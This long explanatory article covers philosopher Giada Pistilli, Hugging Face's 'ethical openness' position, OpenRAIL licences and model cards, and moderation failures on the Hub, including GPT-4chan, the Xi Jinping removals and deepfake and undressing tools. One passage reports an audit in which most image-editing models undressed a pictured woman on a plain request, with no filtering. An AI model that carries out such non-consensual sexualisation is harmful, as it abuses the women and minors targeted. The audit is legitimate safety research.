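# Giada Pistilli on open-source AI, "ethical openness" and governance at Hugging Face

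## Who is Giada Pistilli, and what does "ethical openness" mean?

Giada Pistilli is an Italian philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. From May 2022 until about early 2026 she was Principal Ethicist at Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing AI models, and she led its content policy, the rules on what people may upload there. In 2023 she and eight colleagues set out "ethical openness", the position that people should be able to share AI models openly, and that the site hosting them should limit the resulting harm with safeguards it chooses case by case. This differs both from publishing everything without conditions and from an approach where only the companies that train powerful models control them.

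### From the Sorbonne to Hugging Face

Pistilli took a first degree in political science at Teramo, in Italy, and spent part of 2016 as a trainee with the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee, before moving to the Sorbonne for a master's and then a doctorate in philosophy. In a short magazine profile, *Giada Pistilli, vigie de l'IA*, Gastineau (2024) reports that a philosophy professor at the Sorbonne dismissed the ethics of AI as a non-topic when she proposed to write on it in 2017. Another teacher, Michel Puech, encouraged her to combine her doctorate with work in industry. So from 2019 to 2022 she also worked at Les Petits Bots, a Paris firm, where she led a team of developers and designers on ethical recommendations for the chatbots of French local governments.

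In her doctoral thesis, *For an ethics of conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Pistilli (2024) calls for an ethics of chatbots and the large language models behind them that involves everyone from developers to end users. She also wants engineers and philosophers to work on it together. Both ideas reappear in her writing with colleagues at Hugging Face.

Pistilli came to Hugging Face through BigScience, a research project that built a large language model in the open. Hugging Face hosted the project from January 2021 to May 2022. More than 1,000 people took part, according to Hugging Face (2025), and they produced BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Pistilli coordinated the drafting of the project's ethical charter, a written statement of the values its members agreed to work by, and helped with its documentation and licence,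 according to her biography on Polytechnique Insights' *Giada Pistilli* page. According to Gastineau, the charter brought her to the company's notice. She joined as the project closed, and a month later some of the staff who had worked on BigScience formed a research team on machine learning and society.

Her job there combined research with moderation. As a researcher, she had already co-written a 2022 paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, tends to reproduce American values. As a moderator, she examined the data behind models on the site or tested the finished models, either in response to internal reports or on her own initiative. According to Gastineau, she was looking for discriminatory bias, incitement to violence and risks of manipulation. She knew only a little programming, so she worked with a developer colleague in California who read the code and relied on her to judge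 its implications.

Pistilli no longer holds the post. By April 2026 her website listed her on the science team of Mistral AI, a French company that develops models, where she works on model behaviour and on how well models fit different cultures and languages. She says she spent "nearly four years" at Hugging Face. Her profile on the company's site, Hugging Face's *Giada Pistilli*, still had the old title in early November 2025, so she left between then and April. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), from November, refers to the company's purchase by Nvidia, the AI chip maker. The statements of principle below date from 2022 and 2023, when Pistilli worked at Hugging Face and before the purchase.

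### The Hub, and what "open" covers

Hugging Face's website, the Hub, lets anyone upload and download AI models and the datasets that developers use to train them. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) described models there that generate text, images and interactive content in a letter to the company's chief executive. A Space is a demo on the Hub that lets visitors use a model in their web browser without downloading or installing anything.

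Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users in 2025, along with over two million public models and more than half a million public datasets on the Hub. All three figures had nearly doubled. By July 2026 the Hub had about three million models, according to an AFP report in ABC Color, *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). The pace of growth matters more for moderation than the total. AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) reports that the first million models took over 1,000 days from March 2022, when the count began, and the second million took 335. That second million arrived at roughly 3,000 models a day, too many for any team of ethicists to review each one before it goes online.

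Developers vary in how much of a model they share. The core of any model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whether or not the developer has published anything else. "Open-source" is a term from software, and in its strict sense it means that the developer also publishes the training code and at least a good account of the training data, so that others can study how the model was made and try to rebuild it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else has to use the model through the developer's service.

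People in the field use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. In October 2026 Mistral announced a trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, as an advance in "open-weight performance" and a few lines later ranked it against "open-source models". Deutscher (2026) called it open-source in the headline *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*. When it was announced, the model was in practice closed, since people could use only a preview on Mistral's own service. The company promised to release the weights at the end of the month.

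For preventing harm, the most important distinction is whether a model's weights are open or closed. The developer of a closed model can refuse customers, watch for misuse, and fix a fault for every user at once. A developer who publishes the weights loses most of this control once someone downloads them, because the copy runs on someone else's computer. Publishing the training data as well makes little difference to this.

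### The values the newsletters started from

Hugging Face's staff began publishing newsletters on ethics four months after Pistilli arrived. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had joined the company after leaving Google, signed the *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022) for the "Ethics and Society regulars", an open group of people from across the company. She traced the values of collaboration, responsibility and transparency to the company's beginnings in open-source software, where programmers show their choices under their own names and others can criticise them. Reproducibility became a value when researchers started to keep models and data on the Hub. Staff later added documentation requirements and free courses, which brought an interest in auditability, the ability of outsiders to check how a system was made and what it does.

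Mitchell and the regulars chose not to turn these values into a code, offering "no global list of values or principles." They said they would instead reason about each project from its context and foreseeable effects. They also thought it critical that the regulars were not a dedicated team, because they wanted everyone at the company to share responsibility for the ethical stakes of the work.

This approach closely resembles value pluralism, the philosophical view that there are many genuine values and no single scale on which to rank them. If two values conflict and no ranking settles the matter in advance, somebody has to weigh them afresh each time. Pistilli discussed value pluralism in an interview on AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023), though nothing in the first newsletter credits the approach to her.

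### The argument for ethical openness

The conflict that most concerns a site like the Hub is between openness and the control of risk. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, "Ethical Openness at Hugging Face" (2023), addresses this conflict. It has nine authors, listed in descending order of contribution: Irene Solaiman, Giada Pistilli, Nima Boscarino, Yacine Jernite, Elizabeth Allendorf, Margaret Mitchell, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Nathan Lambert and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni. Pistilli was the second contributor, and the position is the group's. The newsletter uses the phrase "ethical openness" only in its title and never defines it, so readers have to infer its meaning from the argument.

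They start with the benefits of open development, which they write decentralises power by letting many people work on AI that suits their own needs and values, rather than leaving a few companies to decide for them. Speakers of a language with little commercial weight can, for instance, adapt an existing model. Openness also helps people find and prevent harms, since anyone with access to a model can test it for faults its makers never thought to look for. This second benefit is less certain than the first, because somebody still has to examine the models, and with thousands of uploads a day, most probably go unexamined.

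But Solaiman, Pistilli and their seven colleagues also acknowledge that openness means less control of risk. They expect the problem to get worse. As models become more capable, they can produce more kinds of harmful content, while their complexity and the volume of their training data make biases harder to find. The group concludes that moderation and evaluation must improve, rather than that people should stop sharing models above some level of ability. This position holds only as long as the safeguards keep up with the models. The newsletter came out in 2023, and the open-weight models of 2026 are far stronger than those available then.

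Hugging Face trains few of the models on the Hub, but its staff accept in the newsletter that hosting a model can amplify the harm it does, and that this harm often falls hardest on minorities, in ways that depend on the context. For example, a model that writes convincing hate speech can help a researcher train a filter or help a harasser abuse people, so a judgment based on the model alone will be wrong for one of these uses.

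This is why Hugging Face objects to an "all-or-nothing" view of release. A host that can only publish a model or refuse it must treat the researcher and the harasser alike, so it either loses something useful or lets through something harmful. Hugging Face instead wants "more levers of control" over how people share and reuse models. Some involve the developer, such as licences that forbid certain uses, or documents that state a model's limits and biases. Once users have flagged a model as high-risk, the host can also make it less visible, ask its owner to let people download it only on request, or disable access altogether. To choose among these measures, the staff look at where the model comes from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

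The argument against all-or-nothing release seems right. Intermediate measures exist, and a host that uses them will make better decisions than one that doesn't. But the host's measures act only on the copy on the Hub. They can affect how many people come across a model and, to some extent, who gets it. They cannot remove a copy that someone has already downloaded. The nine authors are careful to promise only "less risk of promoting harmful uses or misuses", which is much weaker than promising to prevent them.

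Judging case by case also makes decisions hard to predict, both for developers who wonder whether a model will stay up and for people who want one taken down. The newsletter sets no threshold for "high risk" and gives no rule for cases where, for example, scientific value conflicts with the safety of a minority. This follows from the refusal in 2022 to draw up a list of principles, and it leaves room for judgement.

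### Six kinds of work to encourage

Solaiman, Pistilli and their colleagues wanted both to restrain bad work and to show developers good examples, so that anyone following a common but damaging practice could see an alternative. They reviewed Spaces contributed by the community and drew from them six categories, deliberately named in plain words, to use as tags on the Hub. The definitions here are theirs, and several of the examples come from tools listed in Hugging Face's first newsletter.

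- Rigorous work follows best practice: its makers look for failures and biases, protect privacy and tell users about the limits. A developer who runs a model through Hugging Face's evaluation library, or checks a dataset for skews before training on it, is working in this spirit.
- Consentful work supports the self-determination of the people who use a technology or feel its effects. A small case is the "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of violent or sexual material and leaves visitors to decide whether they want to see it.
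- Socially conscious work shows how technology can support social, environmental or scientific efforts. A model that picks out rare animals in photographs for conservationists would qualify.
- Sustainable work looks for ways to make machine learning less of a burden on the environment, as with tools that track the carbon emissions from training a model.
- Inclusive work widens the circle of people who build AI and benefit from it. Free courses do this, and so do tools that let people inspect training data without writing code.
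- Inquisitive work draws attention to inequality and to who holds power over a technology. The paper on GPT-3's American values, which Pistilli co-wrote, is of this kind.

The categories can conflict. Thorough testing uses energy, and a developer who gathers text in many languages to make a model more inclusive may gather it from people who never agreed. Consent is probably the most demanding of the six, because many of the people a model affects have never visited the Hub and have no warning to click on. Pistilli returned to that problem in a 2025 paper with Trevelin, *Can AI be Consentful?*. The tags help visitors find good work, but they aren't binding, so a developer who falls short in all six categories can still upload a model if it complies with the content policy.

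## How are charters, licences and documentation meant to make open developers accountable?

Pistilli and three colleagues at Hugging Face, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Yacine Jernite and Margaret Mitchell, wanted something firmer than tags. In *Stronger Together* (2023), they argue that the ethical charter, licence and model card published with a model work better together than apart. A model card sets out a model's intended uses, limits, biases and test results. Mitchell was the lead author of the 2019 paper that proposed model cards. Hugging Face funded the research for *Stronger Together*.

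### Ought, shall and can

Ethics concerns how people ought to use a technology, law how they shall use it, and technical documentation how they can use it. Pistilli and her co-authors think each leaves a gap for the others to fill.

Ethical charters are easy to write and ignore. Many AI charters try to apply everywhere and end up too vague to guide anyone, and a company can go "ethics shopping", choosing the principles that suit it. Even the Hippocratic Oath differs between countries. Italian doctors swear never to act with the aim of causing death, while the American version has no such line. A charter also has no legal force, so a project that wants outsiders to respect its values has to put them into a licence or contract.

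Laws can be enforced, but they can permit things that many people consider wrong. US copyright law may let a company train a model on artists' pictures without asking them, but artists who care about consent can still object. Lawyers and ethicists also need to know what a model does before they can judge it. For example, whether a language model violates someone's privacy depends partly on how likely it is to repeat documents from its training data, which someone has to test.

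### Values as "what we care about"

The paper takes its idea of values from the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, for whom values are "what we care about". In this view, people form their values through experience and the customs around them, and can revise them through discussion. General principles matter less, because people have to work out what is good in each situation.

Pistilli and colleagues want the members of a project to write their own charter before they build anything. They regard drafting it as a moral exercise in itself, because it makes members state what they care about and negotiate over it. At BigScience, the volunteer project that trained BLOOM, a working group drafted the charter, participants looked for consensus, and specialists in ethics and law revised the result. Members who disagreed with a value had the right to object. Hugging Face's staff had declined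 to write a list of values for the whole company, but BigScience's list covers only one project and the people who joined it.

A charter based on Dewey's definition reflects what its writers care about, so it may leave out what matters to everyone else. BigScience reduced this risk by drawing researchers from 50 countries, but a small team that doesn't care about harassment could write a sincere charter that never mentions it.

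Pistilli and colleagues also separate intrinsic values, which are good as ends, from extrinsic values, which are good as means, and they class transparency as extrinsic. A company that announces that its AI system collects all its users' personal data is being transparent, but this doesn't make the system moral. Transparency is good when it serves an end such as accountability, for instance because users or regulators can act on what they learn.

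By the same test, openness looks like a means. In its 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face defended openness for its effects, saying that it spreads power and helps outsiders find faults. If openness is a means, a developer who publishes a model's weights should be able to name the good this will do, and has no reason to publish if it does none. BigScience's charter nevertheless lists openness as an intrinsic value, and *Stronger Together* follows it. If openness is valuable in itself, every closed model is a loss of some kind, even where closing it is right. In the charter, BigScience promises release only "taking into account the risks", so openness can give way to other values whether it is a means or an intrinsic value. But treating it as a means fits better with Hugging Face's habit of judging releases case by case.

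### From the charter to the model card

Pistilli and colleagues use the example of reproducibility to show how the documents connect. Research is reproducible if other researchers can repeat an experiment and check its conclusions. BigScience's charter commits the project to reproducibility. The licence then gives people the right to study, reuse and redistribute the model, and the model card lists the hardware and other technical requirements for repeating the training.

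BLOOM's model card lists 384 A100 chips on a French public supercomputer, and 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Few research groups have such machines, so most people who are allowed to repeat the training can't. Pistilli and colleagues want documentation to show such limits, so that a project can test its values against what is feasible and revise them. Another obstacle is that the licence covers the model but not the training data, which anyone repeating the work would also need.

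BigScience wanted BLOOM to be accessible to many people, but its members also felt responsible for what might happen as a result. Their licence therefore opens the model to everyone and lists forbidden uses, while the model card explains the model in terms non-specialists can follow.

### How an OpenRAIL licence binds later users

BLOOM's licence, from May 2022, is an early example of an OpenRAIL (Open and Responsible AI License). It lets anyone use, alter and share the model free of charge, but prohibits 13 kinds of use. People may not, for example, use the model to harass or impersonate others, use it to give medical advice, or publish its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

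Anyone who shares BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must put the licence's restrictions into their own terms and require their users to comply, so that the restrictions reach people who never deal with BigScience. Offering the model through a website counts as sharing, and a new model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly counts as derived. The mechanism resembles "copyleft" software licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute an altered program to share it on the same terms. A later licence, for models from the BigCode project, extends this to documentation by requiring anyone who shares an altered model to publish a model card at least as good as the original.

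These terms make users accountable to the developer but do little to make the developer accountable to anyone. BLOOM's licence supplies the model "as is", makes users responsible for what they generate, and excludes the contributors' liability for damages as far as the law allows. It gives someone harassed by a BLOOM user no claim against BigScience. The charter and the model card put duties on the developers, but these are moral duties that no court will enforce.

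Enforcement against users is also uncertain, and Pistilli and colleagues leave it outside the scope of their paper. Most licences depend on a valid copyright claim, so they are weaker wherever a court doubts that copyright protects a model's weights. National law also varies. German courts have treated breaches of open-source licences as copyright infringement, while in France a rights holder must choose between suing for infringement and suing for breach of contract. The Hub lets developers require users to accept the terms before downloading, and Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, note that courts generally see such agreements as stronger than terms that are only posted on a page. But someone still has to notice a breach and bring a case, and BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a group of more than 1,000 people.

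*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) treats these licences more as tools for establishing norms than as binding contracts. Pistilli and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they hope the restrictions will become a norm among AI developers. That would require many developers to adopt the licences and pass the restrictions on.

### How widely developers use the licences

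OpenRAIL spread fast at first. According to an Open Future Foundation count cited by Gorwa and Veale, the share of model repositories on the Hub with such a licence rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% at the end of January 2023. Some of this growth probably came from altered versions of models that already had the licence. For example, people who publish altered versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator with an OpenRAIL licence, must keep the licence's restrictions.

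OpenRAIL's share of all models has since declined. In RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), a scan of about 2.9 million models, it is the third most common licence family, behind Apache and MIT, two software licences that allow almost any use. Almost 70% of the models have no licence. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* put that share at about half.

OpenRAIL can cover at most roughly 22% of licensed models, or about 7% of all models, because it ranks below MIT, and Apache is about 2.5 times as common as MIT. The true figure is probably lower, since *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports 12.1% for the wider RAIL family, apparently counting only models with a licence. If that share still holds, the RAIL family covers closer to 4% of all models.

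Licence restrictions can also disappear when developers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a 2025 audit of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, found that developers dropped restrictive clauses in 35.5% of cases by publishing under permissive terms. The audit covers many kinds of restrictive licence, but OpenRAIL's rule about passing restrictions on is meant to prevent this failure.

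### What developers document

Documentation of risks is even rarer. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) analysed a June 2024 snapshot of the Hub's 700,072 models. They excluded gated models, whose files users can see only after requesting access or accepting terms, and models that weren't ready for use, which left 456,545. They scanned the model cards for sections on evaluation and on risks, ignoring automatic filler such as "More information needed". About 15.9% of the models reported an evaluation and 2.2% reported risks or limits. Only around 0.1% reported both of these as well as carbon emissions.

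A typical user may encounter better documentation than these figures suggest. Individuals had uploaded almost 88% of the models, and only about 5% were used in apps on the Hub. The count also leaves out gated models, whose developers may document them more carefully. However, the scan only checked whether developers had filled in a section, so some of the 2.2% may have very little written there.

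Chakraborti and colleagues also looked at which developers document risks, using regressions that controlled for factors such as model size, popularity and team size. They started with 7,092 models that met strict definitions of open source, including public training data. The odds that a model's card covered risks were about 2.5 times as high if its developer reported an evaluation.

Among the 789 of these models that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models by test scores, more accurate models were less likely to have a section on risks in their documentation. Each standard deviation of extra accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds. Only about 69 of the 789 had such a section, so the result rests on few cases, and a regression of this kind can't show cause. But the result makes sense if developers are competing for rank, because they get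 attention for high scores but not for listing a model's faults.

In 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation, Pistilli and colleagues predicted that developers would use model cards to comply with it. But Chakraborti and colleagues report that lawmakers have so far largely exempted open-source AI from strict reporting standards. Most cards therefore depend on the goodwill of individuals. In an internal Hugging Face study, people found that the risk section took the longest and was the hardest to complete.

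### The Xi Jinping removals

In an awkward case in 2023, Hugging Face itself enforced a use restriction. A user called WitchHuntTV had uploaded a model that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing, and had a Space named after Winnie the Pooh, a nickname people use to mock Xi. Both relied on so-vits-svc, free software for converting one singing voice into another. Its makers had added terms that prohibited "religious and political activities". Although these terms weren't an OpenRAIL licence, they also restricted what everyone downstream could do with the software.

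In *Ethical issue(s)*, a public notice on the model's page, the Hugging Face moderator julien-c gave two reasons for disabling it. The model broke the software's ban on political use, and it impersonated someone without consent, which violated the Hub's rules. The company disabled the Space for the same reasons after a user, arcadiaaa123, reported it under the same clause in *Legal issue(s)*. Yet the model's card on Hugging Face offered it for study only, forbade songs mocking Xi, and asked users not to make trouble for its maker, who lived in China. The moderator cited no particular song or use, so the ban seems to have applied to the model itself.

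404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, from November 2023, reported that similar models of Joe Biden, then US president, remained on the site. Users accused the company of giving in to the Chinese government. Weeks earlier, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site.

Hugging Face says the makers of so-vits-svc asked for the removals. Its public log of takedown notices lists so-vits-svc as the requester in August 2022, August 2023 and October 2023. In *Legal issue(s)*, a user called arcadiaaaaa, who claimed to be one of the software's authors, also reported a demo under the clause, which gives the explanation some support. But Gorwa and Veale found that the company had at first redacted the August 2023 request, and attributed it to the rights holder only after journalists covered a draft of their article. They also found no request for the Winnie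 the Pooh demo, though the log now lists one. They could not tell whether Chinese officials had put pressure on anyone.

The licence could explain part of the difference in treatment, because the terms of so-vits-svc didn't apply to the Biden models if they used other software. Hugging Face also wasn't removing every imitation of Xi. In September 2024 users reported another Xi voice model, apparently made with different software, and the company still offered it two months later. The ban on impersonation is harder to reconcile with what Hugging Face removed and what it kept, because the ban should protect Biden as much as Xi, whatever the software.

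GitHub, the main site for sharing software, had faced similar requests in 2021. According to Gorwa and Veale, the Chinese side asked it to remove Xi speech synthesisers on the grounds that they broke Chinese law, and GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide. A company can recognise such a demand as openly political and treat it that way, but the same demand looks like routine copyright work when it arrives as a licence complaint.

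Gorwa and Veale doubt that licences make good moderation rules. The Hub's content policy bars material that violates an "applicable License", but Hugging Face has no closed list of the licences it will enforce, so its moderators have to interpret whatever terms developers invent. Some versions of OpenRAIL forbid undisclosed realistic depictions of people, and a moderator would have to decide whether a fake nude is realistic enough to count. Developers have no duty to enforce their own licences, so enforcement falls to the host. Licences then become, in Gorwa and Veale's words, "less consistent, and more narrowly applicable forms of content moderation". They accept that vague terms could help someone get a model that makes pornographic images of them taken down, but expect companies and governments to use the same vagueness against legitimate satire.

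## How does Hugging Face deal with harmful models, and how well has it worked?

Licences help only with models whose developers chose to restrict them, so Hugging Face needs its own rules for the rest. In June 2022, a month after Pistilli joined, it had no rule that fitted its first notorious case. The company has since written a content policy that treats consent as a core value, and it relies heavily on users to report models that break the rules. Reporters and researchers tested this system in 2025 and 2026. They found thousands of models imitating real people, many of them women who had already been targeted with fake pornography, and popular demos whose models would undress a person in a photograph. The company removed some of what they reported, but similar material stayed up.

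### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, made GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, an openly available language model similar to GPT-3. He trained it on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for far-right hate. As a prank, he then ran a chatbot built on the model on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times before he shut it off.

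Kilcher also uploaded the model to the Hub. Visitors could download it with one click, or type into a "playground" on the page and get an answer without installing anything. Gorwa and Veale describe a graduate student who tried the playground four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racial slur. In another, the model turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

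Three days after the upload, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on the model's page that he did not support the experiment. But he offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added more warnings and switched off the playground and the one-click deployment. Researchers who study toxic speech could still have downloaded it, while casual visitors would have found it harder to use. His staff defended this kind of intermediate measure a year later as ethical openness. At the time, however, they kept discussing the case and eventually blocked access completely. They had no content policy to apply and no moderation department like those of the big social networks.

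One user complained that "a model is a tool", so Hugging Face shouldn't restrict it for what people might do with it. Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools, but they think this makes moderation harder and the stakes higher. A hateful post upsets the people who read it, but someone with a model that writes hateful posts can connect it to an automated system and produce as many as they like, as Kilcher had just demonstrated. Moderators therefore have to judge what people are likely to do with a model as well as what is in it.

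### Consent as a core value

By June 2023 Hugging Face had a content policy and was revising it. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) credits the new draft to people with different expertise from teams across the company. Pistilli led the work on content policy, but the reasoning in the announcement is the company's.

Machine learning gives people new ways to use someone else's work, image and private information, and legislators and courts have not settled what rights the other person has. Hugging Face decided not to wait for them and chose to stress the "intrinsic value" of consent "to avoid enabling harm". This wording combines two reasons that Pistilli and her co-authors separate in *Stronger Together*. Consent may be good in itself, and asking for it may also prevent harm. The company added that consent puts the focus on a person's own agency and experience.

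The policy was meant to cover consent both to what users see on the site and to how "people's identities and expressions are represented". The first is fairly easy to arrange, because the site can ask visitors directly through its "Not For All Audiences" warning. Consent is harder to get from people whose faces or voices were used to train a model, because they usually aren't on the site to be asked. To protect them, the company could require uploaders to show that they had permission, or it could wait for somebody to object. In its announcement, the company describes no permission check and instead favours "collaborative resolutions" between users and model owners, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

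This is a sensible way to handle a dispute about biased data or a poor model card, where both sides use the site and care about the model. It works badly if everyone who visits the model's page likes the model and the only person it harms has never heard of it.

### What happens when someone flags a model

Any logged-in user can report a model, dataset, Space or discussion. The report opens a public conversation on the item's page, where the reporter explains the problem and the owner can answer. Hugging Face asks owners to make reasonable efforts to deal with reports, especially detailed ones, and its moderators can close a discussion that turns abusive. Many complaints could end in this conversation, for instance if the owner corrects the model card.

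When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face staff consider its origin, handling and use before choosing a response. They can remove it from the trending list and feeds, disable access to it, or ask the owner to gate it or make it private. The milder measures, gating and privacy, depend on the owner's cooperation.

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on twenty years of a newspaper columnist's work so that it writes in her style, and uploads it. A reader finds fake columns attributed to her, traces them to the model and flags it. The developer replies that he meant it as parody, and adds a warning to the model card. The staff note that he never asked for the columnist's consent, that he replied promptly but his warning doesn't bind users, and that people are passing off the model's text as hers. They might remove the model from the trending list and ask him to gate it,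 so that users must agree to label its output before they get access. If he refuses, or if more fake columns appear, they could disable the model.

GPT-4chan did badly on all three of the same tests. Its data came from a hate forum, its developer treated it as a joke, and he had already used it to flood a website.

In the invented case, nothing happens until a reader notices the fakes and works out where they came from. Public flagging lets outsiders see the reasons for a decision and compare it with others, as they did when the company removed the singing models of Xi Jinping. But a woman who finds a model made to produce sexual pictures of her has good reason not to complain under her own name on the model's public page. The company also takes reports by email, which is probably better for her, though she still has to find the model first.

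### The likeness models of 2025

Likeness models were the first big public test of the consent rule. These are models, or small add-ons to a larger model, made to produce images of a particular real person. Researchers were already studying Hugging Face as a source of them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) analysed data about thousands of downloadable model variants on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site that specialises in image generation, to find out how accessible deepfake generators had become.

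In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, after pressure from its payment processors. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models. Users organised to save copies, and 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025) that they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

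The uploaders gave these models generic names, so visitors to the pages couldn't tell whom they depicted. That defeats a system that relies on visitors to flag models. The vast majority depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media had earlier shown people using such models to make pornography. However, a likeness model makes sexual images only if someone prompts it to. Two models on the list depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock, so a ban on all likeness models would have blocked satire too.

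404 Media concluded that nothing in Hugging Face's content policy explicitly forbade likeness models. This is surprising because in 2023 the company said its policy would address how people are represented, without limiting this to sexual material, and one of its moderators cited impersonation without consent as a reason for disabling a Xi model. The consent rule that 404 Media quoted in 2025 covers sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent". The ban on sexual content made without explicit consent was still in the policy on 29 July 2026, when a US senator's office checked it.

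The clause also concerns content, and a likeness model may contain no sexual images. The company therefore has to decide whether a rule about pictures covers a tool for making them, a difficulty that Gorwa and Veale identified. It seems obvious that the rule covers a tool built expressly to make pornography of a real person, but moderators have to guess whether it covers a general likeness model.

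A week after 404 Media's article, the models were still up. The newsletter Transformer then looked for cases without that ambiguity. Its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. At least one was aimed at sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been on the site for almost five months. This clearly breached the policy, which forbids any sexual content involving minors.

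Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, replied that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and encouraged people to report what they found. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for such models itself. After the reporters sent their links, the company removed some of the models, but several others were still available on 24 July, including a video model of the same actress.

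Transformer also found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the material and that Hugging Face had not banned them. This is the most damaging detail because, although nobody can inspect thousands of new models a day, a moderator who has just removed several pornographic models from one account can check the account's other models.

In 2024 Hugging Face staff had written against this practice in the *Teen Vogue* article *How to Stop Deepfake Porn Using AI*, by Margaret Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni, Elizabeth Allendorf, Emily Witko and Bruna Trevelin. Pistilli was not a co-author, though she later wrote about consent with Trevelin. She was still Principal Ethicist in July 2025, but neither 404 Media nor Transformer quotes her, and her part in the company's decisions that month is unclear.

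Transformer returned to the subject on 25 June 2026, after Pistilli had left. Its article *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes one user who hosted more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. None of the tools had an age restriction. The model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, as was some or all of the material from the users in the first investigation, but most of those users still appeared to have their accounts. Hugging Face did not reply before publication.

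### What AI Forensics tested

In *Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, points out that Hugging Face itself hosts and powers undressing tools offered as Spaces, the Hub's browser demos (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). If the company shuts down such a Space, the service stops, whereas people can keep using a model they have already downloaded. Hugging Face therefore has some of the control over Spaces that the developer of a closed model has over that model.

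Bouchaud and Semenzin report three tests. For the first, on 25 June 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video and look for any check on users' requests or the output. Of the nearly 500 Spaces audited, only about 15 (3%) checked the output, and none checked the requests. Most of those that checked the output used a ready-made filter that flags explicit images, so developers can add a basic safeguard without building their own.

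The language model may have misread some of the code, and searching a Space's code can't reveal safeguards built into the model that the Space runs. The second test addresses the second problem. The researchers gave the models behind the nine leading image-editing Spaces a picture of a clothed woman and a short instruction to undress her, without trying to trick them. The picture was AI-generated to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the models did so. Nine is a small number, but visitors were most likely to use these models.

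In the third test, the researchers studied what people ask image-editing Spaces to do. They put up their own Spaces, with nothing to suggest sexual use, and logged the requests for a week. The Spaces produced no images and showed every user an error message. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A second language model sorted them, and the researchers checked a sample of the results by hand.

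It classed about 790 of the requests (73%) as sexual. Of these, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, so the celebrities in the 2025 reports are not representative of those at risk. Most of the pictures showed ordinary people, although Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many were real and how many were AI-generated.

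The researchers call the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual content would attract more such requests. That is uncertain, because they protected users by recording no accounts or addresses, so the requests could have come from a thousand people or from a much smaller number of persistent ones. Someone who gets an error message may well reword the request and try again, which would push the sexual share up. The figure therefore doesn't show that 73% of the people who use image-editing Spaces want to make sexual images. But even after allowing generously for repeat requests, there was a lot of attempted abuse, and about 50 requests involving children in one week are alarming however many people sent them.

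Bouchaud and Semenzin don't oppose pornography as such, and say that people can make sexual images with AI legitimately and with consent. A filter can't detect whether someone has consented, so it would block some harmless requests along with the abusive ones. But under a policy that requires explicit consent, blocking seems the right default for a tool that undresses whoever is in an uploaded photograph.

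### The company's answer, and the governments'

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and incorporated some of the company's comments. Hugging Face's public response appeared in a WIRED article, which Senator Maggie Hassan cited in a letter to Delangue on 30 July 2026. The company admitted a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

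That may be true, given 1.5 million Spaces built by different people in different ways. But the company could take the narrower step of testing the Spaces themselves. AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate images, in a 5 August update to the web page for its project *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). It ran the prototype on Hugging Face's Spaces and found offending ones without waiting for reports. A host could run a check like this on popular image editors first, where most of the harm is likely to be.

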